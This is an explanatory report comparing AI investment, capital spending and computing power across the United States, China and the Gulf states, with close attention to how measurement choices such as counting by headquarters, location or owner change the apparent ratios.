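# Whether the United States leads in AI investment and deployment: comparisons with China and the Gulf states

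## What it would mean to lead in AI at scale

The United States, China and the Arab Gulf states are spending very large sums to build and deploy artificial intelligence (AI). American officials usually describe this as a race and say that their country is ahead. On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading, that China was second and that "there really is no third place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The White House's AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), is more specific and calls the country the global leader in "data center construction, computing hardware performance, and models".

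A country can lead in how much money it invests in AI, how much computing power it has, how fast it builds, how much its people and firms use AI, or how good its best models are. Analysts measure these in different units and from different records, and a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in another. The White House treats the lead in use as still to be won, arguing that the uses of a technology create growth and jobs.

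### The five quantities

AI investment has two main measures, which overlap very little. Private AI investment is the venture capital, private equity and similar funding that AI companies receive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses this measure for its widely quoted ratio of 23 to 1 between the United States and China. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres (buildings full of networked computers), chips and power equipment. When Microsoft pays for a data centre out of its own profits, capex rises but private AI investment does not change. Both measures can miss spending by state funds.

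Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Chips differ a great deal, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing the capacity of a set of chips by that of one H100, a chip from the American designer Nvidia. Companies use compute for training, which builds a model, typically by running many chips together for weeks or months, and for inference, which runs the finished model each time someone asks it a question. The cost of inference therefore grows with use. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 compute spending of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $16.3 billion, with roughly half going to inference and the rest to research and development. Some comparisons use gigawatts of data-centre power instead of chips. This is a looser measure because ordinary cloud computing is still the main use of American data centres, as industry officials told the Associated Press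 in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

Speed of building means how long a project takes to go from decision to working machines, or how much capacity a country adds in a year. Permits, power lines and power stations affect it as much as chips do.

Deployment covers the number of people and firms with AI tools, the volume of work the models do, the revenue they bring in, and the machines, such as robots, that carry them. The results depend heavily on the question asked. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared three surveys of American and Chinese adoption and found that they contradicted one another. It is also unclear which country to credit when a company in one uses a model from the other. Airbnb, an American company, relies for customer service on Qwen,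 a model from China's Alibaba, which is evidence of both American adoption and Chinese reach. Qwen can spread this way because it is an open-weight model, meaning that Alibaba publishes the trained parameters and others can run and adapt them.

Analysts usually measure model quality by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and analysts often estimate how many months a country is behind the frontier.

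The five quantities form a chain. Investors and companies pay for chips, buildings and power. Engineers use the chips to train and run models, and firms and governments put the models to use. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the bank's geopolitics centre, presents the chain as a loop in which use produces revenue and creates demand for more inference, and so for more hardware, while economic growth replenishes capital. Sustaining this loop is expensive. A July commentary in Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, pointed out that an internet platform could add users at almost no extra cost, whereas an AI company pays for computation on every query and owns hardware that loses value fast.

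Each of these quantities is only loosely tied to the next, though, so a figure for one is a poor proxy for another. A dollar buys more capacity in some countries than in others. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* cites the credit-rating firm Moody's as saying that buildings and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China. Export controls also limit what money can buy, since they require a licence to sell specified chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries or buyers, or forbid the sale outright. Engineers can also get more or less out of the same chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Chinese developers, short of compute, turned to designs that activate only part of a model at a time and to less precise number formats that take up less memory. A cheaper model that is slightly worse may also reach many more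 users than the best one.

The answer depends a good deal on which quantities are compared. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) object that American debate concentrates on chips, cloud services and frontier models, which they think overemphasises American strengths. Their own comparison, for the research firm Rhodium Group, has eight layers, from raw materials and energy to connected devices and applications. They also count the United States together with its allies, which favours the American side because it includes Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

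### Who pays and who builds

In the United States, the largest builders are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The best-known AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent their capacity. Company profits, venture capital, share sales and debt pay for all this, so the pace of building depends on what investors expect AI to earn. CSIS notes that such markets can give a company like OpenAI a high valuation while its revenue is still limited, and that the capital can leave just as easily. A sell-off in AI shares took the S&P 500 down 3.7% on the day Trump claimed the lead.

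China's build-out draws on more kinds of funders. Technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance invest their own money, as do the three big state-backed telecoms operators. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* also lists government budgets, state-dominated banks, equity markets and state-backed venture funds. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* warns that totals for the big technology firms may understate China's spending because it is so dispersed.

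The least familiar of these payers is the government guidance fund, which the state sets up to earn returns and serve industrial policy at once. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, traces the money through one of them. A national fund seeds regional funds, which seed smaller funds, typically run by private venture capitalists. Local officials, who change posts every three to five years, want results before they move on and often require a company to bring business back to their area. Private investors usually insist on a right to sell their stake back to the company if it misses a target. A start-up can therefore face demands for a return in three to five years, even though the national fund nominally invests for 15 to 20. Wang thinks the system wastes capital but still builds industries quickly, much as it did with electric cars.

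The two governments also want somewhat different things. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services, and are not pursuing "artificial general intelligence", a system that would match people at most mental work. China's "AI+" policy of August 2025 set a target of over 70% penetration for AI agents, applications and devices by 2027, though Goujon and colleagues call the policy's targets vague and hard to quantify. The United States puts more emphasis on developing the most advanced systems and China on adoption, although DeepSeek and some other Chinese laboratories also want general intelligence, and Washington has its own adoption programme. A measure that suits one strategy will therefore tend to understate the results of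 the other.

The Gulf states enter mainly through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and through three companies close to the state:

- G42 is an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
- MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment firm that began in 2024 with backing from G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala. Semafor reports that it has raised around $50 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it.
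- Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and builds data centres in the kingdom.

These companies and their governments are investors, hosts and customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. G42 is to host a large computing cluster under a joint UAE–US plan. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, agreed with G42 and OpenAI to use AI models in planning production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

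Such arrangements make it hard to say which country an investment or a chip should be counted under. If investment is counted by the location of the company receiving it, Humain's $3 billion is investment in the United States. Chips that an American firm runs in Abu Dhabi are American by ownership but Emirati by location, and a Chinese developer may be renting chips in a third country over the internet (known as remote access). There is no single right convention, but a comparison is only useful if it applies the same one throughout.

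### Stocks, flows and announcements

Most of the five quantities can be measured as either a stock or a flow. A stock is the amount that exists at one date, such as the chips installed in a country, and a flow is the amount per period, such as the money spent in a year.

| Quantity | At one date (stock) | Over a period (flow) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Total invested since a chosen starting year | Private investment or capex in one year |
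| Compute | H100-equivalents installed | Chips delivered in a quarter |
| Speed of building | None | Gigawatts brought online in a year |
| Use | People using AI; robots in operation | Revenue, volume of queries, robots installed in a year |
| Model quality | Score of the best model | Gain in score over a year |

It is easy to confuse cumulative investment with annual investment. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That total looks substantial beside one year of American investment, but it averages less than $8 billion a year over the 24 years.

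The same figures can show a country's lead growing or shrinking, depending on whether the lead is measured as an absolute gap or a ratio. Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and adds 50 in a year, while country B has 20 and adds 20. The ratio between them falls from 5 to 3.75 because B grew faster, but the absolute gap widens from 80 units to 110. Moody's forecast for the United States and China is similar. Crowdfund Insider reports that Moody's expects the gap in installed capacity to widen although Chinese spending is growing faster.

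World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, by Stanford HAI's count. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity in place at any moment was added in the previous twelve months. A country can therefore keep its lead in installed chips only by continuing to spend, at least while growth stays near this pace.

Announcements can also mislead, because newspapers may quote a project's capacity when it is a target, under contract, under construction or in operation. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) gives several figures for Humain, the largest about 120 times the smallest. Humain has a target of 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. The first phase of its planned campus in Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, has a design capacity of 360 megawatts, of which 100 are under construction. The cloud company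 Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts there, starting in late 2027.

Funding goes through similar stages, from target to commitment to payment. Wang reports that China's guidance funds, excluding those for public-private infrastructure, had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan and commitments of 6.44 trillion. Committed money may still not have been paid in. A finished data centre may also be little used. Chinese developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. More than 100 have since been scrapped, and many facilities have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity.

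### How the comparison became a race

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called for the country to catch up with the leading AI nations by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to JPMorganChase's summary.

In October 2022 the United States made access to compute a matter of policy by restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. Chan argues that the controls slowed Chinese developers in the near term and also pushed Beijing to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips.

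Two events in January 2025 then pointed in opposite directions on how much scale mattered. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a private venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to build data centres across the United States. Reuters' *Trump announces $500b investment in AI infrastructure, aiming to outpace competitors* (2025) gave the sum as "up to $500 billion"; the range was $100 billion to $500 billion by 2029. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Defense One (2025) that competition was shifting from software secrets towards "massive scale hardware AI infrastructure". The same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The model's performance and low training cost made scale look less decisive and suggested that the gap between the United States and China was far narrower than many had thought. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's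 American store.

In May 2025, the United States reached agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE on AI infrastructure, and Amazon's cloud business and Humain announced a separate $5 billion deal.

Chinese leaders do not always accept that AI development is a race. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. Four months later, at a summit of Pacific economies that Xi chaired in Shenzhen, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported.

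## How much money each country puts into AI

Published estimates of American spending on AI range from about four to 23 times China's, mainly because they count different things. The highest ratio compares what investors put into AI companies. The lower ones compare what big companies spend on data centres and chips, and the lowest also includes other costs on the Chinese side.

### Investors' money for AI companies

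Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The figures come from the data firm Quid. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, Quid searches more than eight million company profiles for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, and adds up their funding. The funding counts toward the country where the company is headquartered, wherever its investors are.

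This method captures American AI funding much better than Chinese funding. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026), which republishes the series, lists what it excludes: publicly traded companies, companies' internal research and development, capital expenditure and public funding. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded, so their AI spending isn't counted. Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) reports that Alibaba recently sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to support its AI development. That sale nearly matched China's entire private total for 2025 but doesn't count towards it. Amazon and Google are also excluded, but OpenAI and Anthropic are included, and no Chinese start-up raises nearly as much as they do. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in March 2025, more than three times the Chinese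 total for the year.

The ratio also varies widely with the period and the kind of company. American private investment grew by 160% in 2025 and Chinese by 32%, so in the same data the ratio for 2024 was only about 12 to 1. From 2013 to 2025, American investment totaled $757.3 billion and Chinese $131.8 billion, or 5.7 to 1. For generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), the 2025 figures were $163.6 billion and $1.5 billion, or about 110 to 1, compared with about 11 to 1 for all other AI. The United States also had 1,953 newly funded AI companies to China's 161, or 12 to 1. The 2025 ratio of 23 to 1 is therefore so high in large part because a few American makers of generative models had an exceptional year.

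Lee reports that Chinese start-ups raised over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, more than Quid counted for all of 2025. In the same quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion, according to PitchBook, another data firm. That is more than 10 times as much, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different datasets and the American one covers only three companies.

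### Spending on data centres and chips

Capital expenditure (capex) is a closer measure of what a country is building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capex forecasts that the four largest American spenders have given investors: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. As of October these total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex, and the rest went to its other operations.

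Chinese totals are harder to establish, partly because ByteDance is a private company and analysts rely on press reports of its plans. One such report, cited by Moody's and relayed by Crowdfund Insider, puts its spending at up to $70 billion in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence US vs. China*, by the American fund manager Capital Group, also uses press figures for ByteDance. It shows hyperscaler capex rising from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026 in the United States and from $57 billion to $118 billion in China, which lowers the ratio from 7.5 to 6.7. In June, Goldman Sachs gave similar figures of over $750 billion for five American companies and about $100 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, according to *AI大战* ("The AI war"), a note on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

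The gap narrows when the Chinese total includes more than internet companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, also counts the three state-backed telecoms operators. Rhodium expects Chinese AI capital spending to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of American data-centre investment. The American figure is about 5.8 times the Chinese one, and Rhodium puts China's level at 15–20% of America's.

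In November, a research team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, estimated that capital expenditure by major technology companies in China will be about one-eighth of the US level in 2026. The team put China's total AI-related spending at about one-quarter of the US total, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. China's total is $220 billion, including $160 billion of capital expenditure and $60 billion for training and running models, compared with $840 billion in the United States.

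| Estimate | Year | US figure (numerator) | Chinese figure (denominator) | Ratio | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, private investment | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 | Capex, internal research, publicly traded companies, guidance funds |
| Stanford HAI, same measure, cumulative | 2013–25 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 to 1 | As above |
| Capital Group, hyperscaler capex | 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 to 1 | Government spending |
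| Goldman Sachs in Wallstreetcn, hyperscaler capex | 2026 | Over $750 billion | About $100 billion | 7.5 to 1 | Telecoms operators, state building programmes |
| Rhodium Group, AI capex | 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8 to 1 | Spending by companies outside its sample |
| China Finance 40 Forum team in The Korea Times, big-company capex | 2026 | Ratio only | Ratio only | 8 to 1 | Smaller companies, running costs |
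| Same team, all AI spending | 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion | 3.8 to 1 | Possibly US running costs |

All the 2026 rows are forecasts. The forecasts for China have been rising. Lee cites a late-2025 Goldman Sachs estimate of just over $70 billion for the leading internet companies. Rhodium expects Chinese spending to rise a further 39% in 2027, to $193 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies could reach $1 trillion that year, a rise of about 37%, so on these two forecasts the ratio of American to Chinese spending would stay about the same.

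Capex in China depends on the supply of AI chips as much as on what companies can afford, so a low figure does not always mean they are unwilling to spend. Tencent's capex declined during 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips, and Rhodium expects spending to pick up in 2026 partly because chips have become easier to get.

### How much state money would change the ratio

Guidance funds are the best-documented omission from the 23-to-1 ratio. The $184 billion that Stanford HAI cites for them comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which compiled records of 1,863 Chinese government funds. The economists traced the money through up to four layers of ownership until they reached a company that makes or sells something, then identified the AI companies by searching business registrations for keywords.

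The simplest correction takes the even average for 2000–2023, $7.7 billion a year, and adds it to China's $12.4 billion:

285.9 ÷ (12.4 + 7.7) ≈ 14

Spreading the total evenly across the whole period is crude, because very little of the money can have arrived in the early years. Local governments set up most of their funds after 2012, and according to Beraja and colleagues, the funds' AI investment grew steadily from 2015. If all of the money had arrived over ten years, the annual average would be $18.4 billion and the ratio about 9 to 1. Actual amounts in the later years may have been higher, since investment was growing.

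Other evidence suggests a smaller correction. The keywords include "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and they produced a list of 1.4 million AI firms, many of which surely do little that an investor in OpenAI would count as AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that guidance funds put at most some billions of dollars into AI at private companies in 2018, and thought even that might be too high. Its estimate fits the even spread better than the ten-year one. Some of the guidance funds' money may also be in the $12.4 billion already, because Quid's data include stakes held by governments, and 4,115 of the 9,623 AI companies that the funds backed also had private investors.

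The larger problem is that the fund data stop in mid-2023, while the ratio is for 2025. Governments were creating fewer funds by then, about 115 a year from 2019 compared with 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. But Beijing launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan in 2025 and announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Nobody has published how much the funds paid to AI companies in 2025. Even if the entire $184 billion had arrived in 2025, American private investment would still have been almost 1.5 times the Chinese total.

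The $912 billion that some reports give as Chinese state spending on AI is the funds' total for all industries. AI companies received between a fifth and a quarter of it. The mistake is easy to make because *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, opens with $912 billion going "into strategic industries like AI" and gives the AI share further down. Counting the full sum, $91 billion a year, as AI spending would bring the ratio below 3 to 1.

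A fair correction would also add American public money, but there is little of it. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants over 2013–2024, or $1.7 billion a year. Including it leaves the ratio at about 14 to 1 under the even spread. The two kinds of public money also have different uses, since a contract buys a product for the government and a guidance fund buys a share in a company.

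### Whether the wider Chinese count includes chips twice

Adding spending on training and inference to capex can count the same chips twice. Suppose Alibaba buys servers for $100 million and rents them to a model developer for $30 million a year. The purchase counts as capex, and the rent counts as the developer's spending on training and inference. Together they come to $130 million in the first year, even though the rent is how Alibaba recovers what it paid for the servers.

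This arrangement is as common in China as in the United States, and Rhodium describes China's laboratories as major customers of the Chinese hyperscalers. The overlap is only partial, because rent also covers electricity, staff and the owner's profit, none of which is capex, and a developer may be renting chips in another country. Capex can also leave out a large share of spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent made around 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it recorded under operating cash flow, compared with 59 billion yuan of capex. So some of the $60 billion is additional spending, but adding all of it would overstate the total.

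The American total is a more serious problem. The team's $840 billion is close to other forecasts of American capital expenditure alone, and The Korea Times doesn't break it down. One-eighth of $840 billion is $105 billion, roughly what Goldman Sachs expects the four big Chinese internet companies to spend, which suggests that the team used the same American total for both ratios. If so, the ratio rose from one-eighth to one-quarter because the team counted more spending for China but not for the United States. OpenAI alone spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, so a matching addition to the American total would be substantial.

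Without training and inference, China's total is $160 billion and the United States' is $840 billion, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. That puts China at about 19% of the US total, within Rhodium's range of 15–20%. The team is right that the capex of a few internet companies understates China's effort, and counting more companies accounts for about half of the narrowing it reports. The other half depends on the $60 billion.

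The same team found a wider gap in AI spending's contribution to economic growth. It expects rising investment by the big American cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US growth in gross domestic product (GDP) this year, and AI capital spending by all Chinese companies to add less than 0.4 points to China's. These numbers reflect how fast spending is rising relative to the size of each economy, so they are a poor measure of which country is getting more computing power.

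People in Chinese debates can use either a small or a large investment gap to support their arguments. The team's report appeared a month after the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called for more public confidence in the country's progress in AI. The July commentary in Caixin Global treated the shortfall in capex as a danger. It argued that China, which lacks America's exuberant stock market, should pay for computing centres with state-backed finance and bank credit, even if some of the projects prove wasteful.

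### What the same money buys

Goldman Sachs analysts argued in the June note that the spending gap between China and the United States overstates the gap in computing power. Chinese data-centre capacity had reached 60% of the American level by mid-2025, far more than capex of $100 billion in China against $750 billion in the United States would suggest. The analysts said this was because data centres cost much less to build in China and the state directs a large part of AI-related investment there, including a planned 2 trillion yuan for a national computing network between 2026 and 2030.

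The 60% figure covers every kind of data centre, so it is a poor guide to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. If so, all other owners combined, including Chinese ones, have only about 41% as much as those five, and China's AI capacity must be well below 60% of the American level. The comparison also sets accumulated capacity, much of which China built before the current boom, against capital spending for 2026 alone. The International Energy Agency put total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China, according to Crowdfund Insider, which puts China at 54% of the American level.

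Cheaper construction in China narrows the gap only modestly, because most of the money goes on equipment. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, and 35% on data centres. If the data centres cost half as much in China and the equipment cost the same, a Chinese company would pay 17.5% less for an equivalent site, and Rhodium's ratio of 5.8 to 1 would fall to 4.7 to 1 in terms of what the money buys. The halving is only an illustration, and the assumption of equal equipment prices is doubtful because export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy.

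State spending could matter more. At the exchange rate Rhodium uses, 2 trillion yuan over five years is about $60 billion a year, and adding all of it to Rhodium's Chinese total would bring the ratio down to 4 to 1. But Lee writes that the authorities were reportedly still considering the plan and had not settled the details. If the telecoms operators do some of the building, Rhodium's total would also already include part of the money.

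### Where Gulf money is counted

The Gulf states receive little private AI investment by Stanford HAI's measure. Saudi Arabia ranked tenth in the world in 2025, with $2.03 billion. The UAE was not in the top 15, so its companies must have received less than Sweden's $0.97 billion, the lowest figure on the list. The UAE's total from 2013 to 2025 was $4.24 billion.

Quid's headquarters rule keeps the Gulf states' figures low. Money that Emirati funds such as MGX put into American laboratories counts as American, as does Humain's $3 billion stake in xAI, which alone exceeds Saudi Arabia's total for 2025. The rule makes almost no difference to the American lead over China. Moving that $3 billion from the American total to the Saudi one would lower the American total by about 1% and more than double the Saudi total. Stanford HAI's ranking is therefore a very poor measure of how much the Gulf states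 invest, though it is a reasonable guide to where AI start-ups are based.

Capex totals have a similar problem, which does affect the comparison with China. The usual American totals include the hyperscalers' spending worldwide, so an Amazon data centre in Saudi Arabia counts as American. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to isolate the spending that is physically in the United States. It starts from the consensus forecast of $794 billion for American hyperscalers, subtracts what these companies spent in 2022, because it attributes nearly all the increase since then to AI, and adds spending by other companies exposed to AI. Where possible, it excludes leases that another company may also have reported as capex. It then divides the total between countries using the announced locations of projects.

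The bank's economists estimate that AI investment will total about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are hard to verify, but two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other using official investment and trade data, gave similar totals. The U.S. figure is about 4.2 times Rhodium's figure of $139 billion for China. However, the U.S. figure counts spending by location, while Rhodium counts by company and so includes what Chinese companies build abroad. Counting both by location would lower the Chinese figure somewhat.

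Some of the American money goes to China. Lee gives the example of InnoLight, a Chinese maker of the optical parts that connect servers. Its revenue outside mainland China more than tripled in the first half of 2026 to 39.6 billion yuan, while its mainland revenue rose by 7.7% to 2.2 billion yuan. Nearly 95% of its sales come from outside the mainland, largely because of the data-centre boom overseas.

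### Pledges and money spent

Stargate's pledge of $100–500 billion, spread over the five years to 2029, comes to $20–100 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that major American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Counting Stargate's full $500 billion in a one-year comparison with China would more than double apparent American spending on the basis of an announcement.

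Adding Stargate's headline figure to American capex and private investment could mean counting the same data centre three times. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity for Stargate. Oracle's purchases of chips and buildings for that contract are part of its capex. OpenAI's payments to Oracle are compute spending, and OpenAI covers some of its costs with money from investors, which Stanford HAI records as private investment.

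Company guidance is firmer than a pledge but still changes. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Signed commitments can also be much larger than current payments. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, after spending $51.4 billion on capex in the quarter. Capex can also exclude much of a project's cost. Meta is to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, with other investors paying most of the initial cost, and then lease the centres from 2028 and 2029.

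By the end of September, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent over $515 billion of the $720–740 billion they expect to spend in 2026. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had spent 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) by the end of June. That figure excludes ByteDance and the telecoms operators, so the Chinese total for 2026 relies more on plans and press reports than the American total does.

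## How much AI computing power each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Other estimates range from 5 to 1 up to 16 to 1. They differ mainly because analysts assign chips to countries in different ways and because much of China's stock is hard to find.

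### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Most of the estimates start from the same calculation:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip ÷ peak operations per second of one H100

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. In Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 as about 2.5 each.

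China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number since 2022 but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch data reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. The average chip that went to China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip that went elsewhere.

Peak speed is how fast a chip could run if it never had to wait for anything. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the same formula but warns that the formula leaves out memory capacity, memory speed, software quality and networking. Networking matters because a large model runs across many chips that constantly exchange data. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to its *AI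 chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute. A country's share could be different on the new index, depending on its mix of chips.

China's figure probably overstates its useful computing power because of software problems. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. An H100-equivalent of Ascend chips is therefore probably less useful for training than one of Nvidia chips.

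The formula also counts idle and busy chips equally. If two countries had equal totals but one used its chips 60% of the time and the other 30%, the first would do twice as much computing. This is a practical concern because some Chinese data centres have stood mostly empty, but nobody has published the utilisation rates needed to correct the totals for either country.

### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

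Oracle has an AI data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. Its tenants are likely Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026. A count by location would assign the site's chips to Indonesia, one by ownership would assign Oracle's chips there to the United States, and one by use would assign most of them to China.

A count by location shows which country has to supply the electricity and which government physically controls the machines. A count by owner shows who collects the income and chooses whom to rent to. A developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own in a country where it has no office, so a count by use is the best guide to what a country's laboratories can build. It is also the hardest to make, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers.

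The distinction affects the American total less, because American companies often rent from one another. For example, Anthropic uses the whole capacity of a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, the company that now holds Elon Musk's AI business, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. All three counts would assign that capacity to the United States.

### Three estimates and their errors

Epoch's figures of 72% and 10% are based on where the computing power is located. Epoch uses customs records to track chips and servers between countries, and adds an estimate of what China produces for itself. The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026), so most chips are first shipped from there. According to Banyan Hill, the United States took 60–63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025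 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Its share of the total stock is therefore still rising.

Customs records can be badly wrong. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An estimate based on Malaysia's records would miss more than $3 billion of equipment that China's records include.

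Epoch AI also estimates AI computing power by owner. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The five big American hyperscalers had 71%, so the share of all American companies must be higher. These estimates start from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales, for example, by combining the company's AI revenue with its chip prices, then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. It then uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out roughly who bought them.

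The Chinese figure understates China's AI computing power because it leaves out smuggled chips. It also covers only one Chinese chip designer, Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

The oldest of the three estimates comes from a list of individual AI supercomputers, or clusters. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the listed performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data but treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

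The list had gaps in China but still gave it a higher share than the customs records do, probably because the list had gaps elsewhere too. It left only about 10% for all countries other than the United States and China, compared with 18% in the customs estimate. The American figure also looks too high for its date, since the United States had been taking only 60–63% of new compute until the end of 2024. Most of the compute now in existence arrived after May 2025, so the 75% and 15% figures are out of date.

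Satellite images have since made such lists more reliable, but only for the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database built from images, permits and other public records. At launch, the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world total. To calculate a country's share from it, analysts would have to guess at the rest.

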